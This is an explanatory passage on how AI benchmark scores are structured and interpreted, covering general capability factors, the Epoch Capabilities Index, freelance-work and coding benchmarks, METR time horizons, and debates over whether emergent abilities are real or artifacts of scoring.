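A correct ranking also does not show how capable the models are. In Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment, the nine designs ranked identically on both datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset. A safety rule that applied to any model above 55% would have covered all nine designs on ImageNet but only some of them on the new dataset.

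## Do benchmark scores reflect a general ability that carries over to real work?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so a single number can summarise a model's results fairly well. That number even predicts scores on tests that were not used to calculate it, but it is worse at predicting useful work. In late 2025, models with excellent test scores still failed nearly all the freelance projects that researchers gave them. That gap has since narrowed a lot, but others have narrowed less or have not been measured again.

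### From a table of scores to a common factor

The case for a general ability starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. With only two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart. If the two scores are positively correlated, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along that direction is a single score that can replace the original two. The second component runs at right angles to the first. With more benchmarks, the method keeps adding directions, each covering as much of the remaining spread as possible.

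Researchers usually report the share of total variance along each component. For two benchmarks with equal spread and a correlation of r, the first component's share is (1 + r)/2. That is 90% if r is 0.8, and 50% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. For k benchmarks with equal spread and an average correlation of r, the first component's share is at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Factor analysis is a closely related method that psychologists use on intelligence tests. It splits each score into a part that comes from one or more shared factors and a part specific to that test.

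Three studies have applied these methods to language models. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used published results from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models from 21 families, each a series of models in different sizes from one developer.

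| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80%; first three: about 97% |

Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic", and they labelled their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Much of the apparent contradiction with the other two studies comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues let the factors correlate with one another, which spreads the common variance over all three. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above a single first component would account for at least 58% of the variance. They also had few models for so many tasks, and the fit was poor (0.70 on an index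 where 0.95 is the usual minimum), although a second analysis with a different method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

Their language-modelling factor consisted mostly of tests scored in bits per byte, which is a measure of loss. Its correlation with the reasoning factor was only 0.22, and the sample was too small to rule out zero. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score worse on the language-modelling factor and better on the reasoning one. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training weakens the relationship between loss and ability.

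Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on different tests, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor was also stronger in models than in people, for whom it usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. One reason is that benchmarks have far more questions than intelligence tests, so chance affects the scores less. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, since most were parts of MMLU and none required spatial reasoning. For that reason, Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor general intelligence and left open whether it reflects an ability to solve new problems or just a lot of learned expertise.

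The first component that Ruan and colleagues found is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mostly programming. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so families differed mainly in how much ability they got from the same compute. The researchers then used the components to predict results on tests outside the original table. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. This is better evidence for a general ability than any share of variance, because a summary of eight tests would not necessarily predict results on other tests.

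### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs an almost complete table of scores, but most benchmark scores for frontier models are missing. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score close to the maximum, and people rarely run new benchmarks on old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a complete table.

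They got around this with a version of item response theory, the method described earlier for estimating ability from exam questions of different difficulty. Here each benchmark plays the part of a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models one and two units above the difficulty score 73% and 88%, and models one and two units below it score 27% and 12%. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates similar models more sharply, but it soon becomes useless because models pass quickly from very low scores to very high ones.

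An invented example shows how this connects models that have only a medium test in common. Suppose all slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the medium test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model B, which never took the easy test, scores 73% on the medium one, so its capability is 3. It scores 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. The equation then predicts that B will score 95% on the easy test and A will score 12% on the hard one. Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones.

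Only the difference between C and D matters in the equation, so someone has to choose the zero point and the unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version that Epoch AI keeps up to date, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It covers 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Epoch AI also publishes a chart that converts an index value into expected scores on each benchmark, which are easier to interpret.

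One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, the errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues mention another analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A highly specialised model can therefore get a low index value despite excelling in its own field.

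### Why scores might rise together

Height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though no single ability lies behind them. Language models' benchmark scores could be correlated for a similar reason. A larger model trained on more text gets better at law, arithmetic and reading together, which would make the scores correlate even if the skills were separate inside the model. Developers also train their models on similar web text and similar kinds of problems, so a newer model has usually had more preparation for every test.

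*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the first factor is largely a stand-in for model size, both in studies like Ilić and Gignac's and in the components that Ruan and colleagues found. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that the general factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose steadily with the number of parameters. After they separated out that factor, the remaining skill at following precise instructions depended on how developers had tuned a model, not on its size, and the remaining skill at one test of loose, story-based reasoning fell slightly as models grew.

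Size can't be the whole explanation, though. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear relation with size would account for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. *Quantifying construct validity* proposes a statistical model in which size can influence several distinct abilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with some allowance for measurement error. This model predicted results on new benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. So there do seem to be abilities worth measuring beyond size, but probably several rather than one general ability.

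Why the tests correlate may not matter to someone who only wants to predict scores, as long as the cause stays the same. If they correlate because developers train their models in similar ways, the correlation will last only while developers keep doing so. A developer that put most of its effort into a single skill could produce a model much better at that skill than the index suggests, much as the driving-school example in the opening section showed for exam marks.

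Another objection is that many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies or mixtures of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac anticipated this and repeated their analysis on 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, with progressively stricter rules against near-copies. They got very similar results each time. They couldn't do the same for the choice of benchmarks, which aren't a random sample either. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

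The sample matters most at the top of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor after adjusting for differences between contributors and types of tuning. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without showing which of the strongest is best.

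Near-duplicate tests distort the index, just as they distort plain averages. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves roughly doubles its weight. Fitting the equation to individual questions would solve the problem, but many benchmarks publish only overall scores. Users can choose their own benchmarks or weights, which makes the judgement about how much each benchmark should count explicit but doesn't remove it.

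### Equal steps on the scale

Ranking models requires only their order, but claims about the speed of progress also assume that a ten-point gain means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

The S-shaped curve determines how far apart scores are on the scale. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. The scale also depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in slope and difficulty. A somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well and leave the models in the same order but with different gaps between them. Ratios mean even less than gaps. GPT-5 is at 2.65 on one version of the scale and 150 on the other, so calling a model "10% more capable" has no meaning on either.

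*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this can matter in practice. Zhu built a similar capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to calculate how fast the price of AI services was falling for a given level of quality. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and six of these showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving out the six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the gaps in capability between them. Across all the versions Zhu tried, the estimated price fall ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 a year on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out the six benchmarks lowered the estimate by 0.40 or 0.51 under two ways of handling measurement error, and by 0.17 under a third, though the 0.17 difference could have been chance.

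Epoch AI replies that the index is linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" at any level. It adds that absolute values are meaningless and that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. This claim is modest but hard to check, because nobody has an independent measure of impressiveness.

A better reply is to tie the index to something with natural units. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variance. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 62% among those with enough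 data. The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The link to task length makes score gains easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that equal gains in score are equal gains in ability. A rise from one-minute to two-minute tasks adds five points, and so does a rise from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks. The second gain is much larger if measured in hours, but the two are the same if measured in doublings. The data fit both descriptions, so the same models can appear to improve steadily on one chart and at an accelerating rate on another.

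Like the benchmarks, most of METR's tasks are test problems that a program can mark. The high correlation with time horizons (85%) is therefore between two sets of test scores, and isn't evidence about ordinary work.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. It contains 240 freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, collected from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with that of the professional who was paid for the job, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

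When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The record rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by mid-2026 Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Both used better supporting software than earlier agents, so the models account for only part of the gain. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

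The low scores of 2025 might mean that freelance projects need abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, such as noticing what a client would object to, or that they need more of the same general ability. The S-curve makes the second explanation plausible, because scores on a hard test stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. As an illustration, on a curve with a fixed slope, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a gain in ability of 3.3 units divided by the slope, and another gain of that size would raise the score to 95%. Nobody knows whether the index follows such a curve, but the speed of the rise is evidence against the idea that paid projects were out of reach for models that did well on tests.

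Even a model with a high automation rate would be untested on part of most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of paid work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. However, the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole job. For example, a freelancer has to find out what the client wants, but the projects in the Remote Labor Index begin after someone has written that down.

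### Code that passes its tests

Software allows an unusually direct comparison between benchmark scores and real work, because the same code can be scored automatically and judged by a professional. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, which counts a change as a success if it passes the project's tests. METR asked maintainers of these projects whether they would accept the changes. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

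The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to a summary of the study on daily.dev. They objected to poor code quality, to changes that broke other parts of the program, and sometimes to changes that didn't do what was needed.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and might reject good work too, so METR included changes by human programmers as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of the agents', the agents' adjusted acceptance rate is 35/70, or 50%. The finding that maintainers would reject about half already includes this kind of adjustment.

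The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what models can do. Weaker evidence suggested that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than the automatic scores. If that held for later models, the benchmark would overstate progress as well as usefulness. The study didn't include agents from late 2026, which might have closed this gap or might only pass the tests more often.

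### Time horizons inside AI companies

A model's time horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes for a success rate of 50%, but only 27 minutes for 80%. People often read "five hours" as meaning that a model can do anything a person does in five hours, which these figures don't support. An employer who can't easily check the model's work would care more about the 80% figure.

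The tasks also differ from most office work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, none involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe penalties for a mistake. These are specific reasons to expect a model to do worse in an office than on the test. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers, because scores for paid projects have risen quickly along with time horizons.

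Published internal data from OpenAI and Google allow a rough check of whether benchmark scores carry over to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these data with time horizons estimated from capability index scores. In real research work, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The index-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

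Part of this gap comes from timing different people. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as two and a half hours might take an employee 15 minutes. Dividing the index-based estimates by ten still leaves them about three to four times too long. Ten is the upper end of the range, so the true gap is probably larger. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual extrapolations predict, and that the gap was therefore widening on this measure.

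Benchmark scores could plausibly rise faster than performance on real work, because reinforcement learning and most benchmarks both need answers that a program can check. Developers therefore train models most intensively on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that recent gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's in-house version of the index, which covers easily checked tasks and so may overstate real improvement. The general factor in benchmark scores may partly reflect ability on checkable tasks specifically.

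The latest evidence is more favourable to the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but this does not show that the gap between the checkable and hard-to-score tasks is closing. That would require comparable scores for both, and the latter are hard to score because people disagree about what a good result is.

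Collecting such scores is also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks or judging the results.

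## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them look sudden?

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. If a dangerous skill followed that pattern, tests on smaller models would give no warning. Much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score and test models, but some of it remains under finer-grained scoring, and for some purposes the score that rises abruptly is the one that matters.

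### Flat scores followed by a rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. The table shows the model in which each of four abilities appeared.

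| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Not repeating common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

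A flat curve can mislead people, as it did on the Word in Context benchmark. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

However, the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design could explain the difference.

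BIG-bench's ratings of how steadily and how abruptly scores rise with model size are called linearity and breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues list recognising figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks with high breakthroughness. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a BIG-bench formula for abruptness:

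score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in results from one model to the next larger one. The score is negative if the highest result comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a score of 85/10, or 8.5, while a steady rise through 5%, 33%, 62% and 90% gives about 3. But 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% gives 850, so the score depends heavily on how little the results change before the jump.

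### Answers that must be wholly right

Wei and colleagues noticed that scoring could hide progress. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where their accuracy was flat. Schaeffer and colleagues developed this into a general explanation. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

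| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves throughout, but someone who looked only at wholly correct answers would see almost nothing and then a leap. If the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the accuracy is

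accuracy = exp(−k/N^a)

where k and a are fitted constants, and longer answers have a larger k. Token errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that the formula gives curves of about the right shape.

A well-known case shows how well this can work. Berti and colleagues cite results in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. The formula, fitted to the two smaller models, predicts about 72% for the largest, or anywhere from 63% to 81% if the 1% was rounded from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%. The jump looks startling on an ordinary chart, but a forecaster with the right formula would have expected something close to it, although the right formula is easier to choose after seeing the third result.

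Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though the answer is a single letter. A model usually gets a point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question of a two-option test, accuracy would go from 0% to 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The same answers improved steadily when the researchers instead counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct them. They also generated many more problems and found that even the smallest model was sometimes exactly right.

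Berti and colleagues object that counting corrections may be a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 9724, then 2724 needs only one correction but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the results from the larger test are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This is a fair objection to the claim that the jumps disappear, but a steep curve can still be predictable. The bigger problem is that the experiment included no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it couldn't show the shape of the curve where it rose most.

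Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of 39 BIG-bench scoring rules showed any sign of jumps, and that more than 92% of the jumps in a hand-made list appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice rule. These figures are less decisive than they seem, because if most BIG-bench tasks used those two rules, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues add that an abruptness score had to exceed 100 to count as a possible jump, which would exclude the rise from 5% to 90% that scored 8.5.

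A few abilities seem to jump even when the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers. Wei and colleagues found sharp rises on French–English translation and three other tasks scored this way. But scores that give partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU, a common translation score, rewards matching sequences of up to four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a slight change in the error rate per token changed the BLEU score sharply. The translation result is therefore weak evidence of a real jump.

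Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models that had shown none. Networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

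These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that real jumps may exist. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a possible example, a retrieval task that no Transformer can solve without a minimum number of layers.

### Gains too small for the test

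A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A model ten times as reliable still has a 90% chance of scoring zero. The test would probably not show the improvement, and when a much larger model finally scored well, its ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such small success rates by letting a model try each question up to 100,000 times, stopping once it had one or two correct answers. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. They tested models they had trained themselves, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, rose steadily with model size. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task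 often cited as emergent, the success rates closely followed the accuracy formula given above.

This is better evidence than a change of metric, because the answers still had to be right. Hu and colleagues point out that a smoother metric doesn't explain a jump in exact-match accuracy, which is often what people care about. But their largest model succeeded on Emoji Movie only 0.26% of the time. The experiment found hidden progress on the flat part of the curve, but it didn't reach the steep part. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small gains.

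Not every task followed the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must learn an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, performance increasingly outpaced the formula, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues also proved that requiring several correct steps can't by itself cause this acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows the formula at its own pace, the easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the slowest step limits the whole task, so progress slows relative to the formula. Compounding errors can make an ordinary chart look abrupt, but they don't explain the acceleration on those five tasks.

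In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) looked for errors compounding over longer chains of reasoning. Their questions combine Korean customs with simple arithmetic. One type takes five steps to find a date in the lunar calendar, and another takes up to seven to find someone's zodiac animal. A model that gets each of seven steps right half the time will reach the correct answer less than 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, that rises to 48%.

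Weaker models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply among models with more training compute. OpenAI's o1 did best, averaging 45%. Son and colleagues put the threshold for this rise at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems about ten times too high. They place the rise at Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens. Their own formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model.

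A language model compared each answer with a worked solution and found the step where it went wrong. Straight lines fitted to the weaker models' results predicted how the five best models would do on every intermediate step, but not on the last one. For the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for a large model, so Son and colleagues suspect that errors built up over the earlier steps. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether multiplying the steps' success rates reproduces the final scores. Each type also had only 50 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 1% would score zero about 60% of the time.

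### A threshold that survives smoother scoring

Du and colleagues make the best case that some thresholds are real. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and did 28 smaller training runs, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores on each of 12 tasks against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

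Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using two continuous measures. The first was the probability of the correct option, which also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to argue that jumps disappear. It squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the ideal one (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), then adds up the squares, so lower is better.

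The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this can happen without any learning about the questions. On a test with four options that are correct equally often, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, although its probabilities don't depend on the question either. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore only shows that the model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues found that scores became better than 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

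Du and colleagues make the same objection to one of the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which switching to the Brier score removed the jumps on four BIG-bench tasks. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks. They had to infer how the published scores had been scaled, so this result is less certain than the one from their own models.

The perplexity of the correct answer isn't a safe substitute either. Like the task loss discussed earlier, it can improve while the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong option.

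Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. This explains why a small model with enough training can acquire an ability that once seemed to require a large one. However, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. The evidence for it comes mainly from the three large models, because the smaller runs stayed close to chance on all four tasks.

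The scores also climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping to a high level. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have missed the improvement, but anyone testing the model regularly during training would have seen it begin. Gains of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed before the threshold, since chance accuracy on MMLU has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

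### Familiarity with the test

A small model might have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but not how to answer a multiple-choice question with the letter of an option. Its score would then stay at chance until it learned the format, and knowledge it already had would seem to appear all at once.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this kind of effect. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a test while training a model, for example by including many questions of the same type. This isn't cheating, unlike training on leaked test questions. As in the earlier comparison of GSM8K and MathQA, the researchers corrected for it by giving every model the same practice before the test, in this case through fine-tuning.

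Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that emergent behaviour largely vanished after this adjustment, including in cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain. Accuracy on MMLU began to rise at a much smaller scale. Old and new models also followed the same scaling curve, although newer models had seemed to get more ability from the same compute before the adjustment.

This is a serious challenge to claims about emergence that compare models from different developers. It is harder to apply to Du and colleagues' models, which all had the same training data. Those models might still have learned MMLU's format only once their loss fell to 2.2, but Du and colleagues note that RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. They think MMLU is harder because the model has to know the answer, whereas RACE supplies a passage that contains it. GSM8K doesn't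 use lettered options, so learning a multiple-choice format can't explain its results.

Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures, from what a model can do as it stands to what it can do after a little more training. Both scores can be correct, even if the ability appears at different scales in each. For safety testing, the score after fine-tuning is often more informative, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can give it the same training.

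### When all-or-nothing scoring is the right choice

A jump may have been unpredictable even if someone later finds a metric that improves smoothly. Measuring loss on correct answers requires having those answers, and nobody may have written them down for a new kind of danger. Forecasters also need to know how the smooth metric relates to success on the task. A model that gets 90% of tokens right will get 35% of ten-token answers fully right, but only 12% of twenty-token answers. The same jump can therefore be a product of the scoring, as people who call such jumps a mirage claim, and still surprise forecasters.

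The score that jumps suddenly may also be the better measure of harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong, so that completing most of the steps does not cause most of the damage. As a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues recognise that the best metric depends on what people care about, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements have thresholds of this kind.

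The number of attempts matters too. If an attacker can see that an attack has failed and easily try again, ten independent attempts with an 11% chance of success will succeed at least once 69% of the time. Even a 0.1% chance becomes 63% over 1,000 attempts. Such attacks become dangerous while scores on an ordinary test are still close to zero, and counting rare successes, as Hu and colleagues did, would reveal the danger earlier. If the first failure alerts the victim, the chance of success on a single attempt is a better measure of the danger, and that chance can rise very steeply.

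## Where do real jumps come from, and do frontier models show them?

Scoring explains many apparent jumps, but some changes inside neural networks really are abrupt, and researchers have traced a few of them in small models. Public evidence on frontier models shows that progress sped up in 2024 and that some releases were well ahead of the trend, but it doesn't show whether any ability appeared suddenly during training.

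### Induction heads

The best-documented case is a mechanism for continuing repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied it in 34 Transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the mechanism makes "sat" more probable. It needs two attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information between tokens. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer. It uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier "cat" and makes that token more likely to come next.

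Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had grown to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot feed one attention head's output into another, showed neither change.

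This change is large enough to see in the overall loss, which briefly falls more steeply and leaves a bump in the curve. Most new skills affect too few tokens to do that, but this one affects many because repetition is common in text. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

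To test whether induction heads cause the improvement rather than just appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them. One-layer models then improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 checkpoints. The change also happens in roughly the first 1–2% of a large model's training, so anyone who tests only finished models would miss it.

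### Grokking

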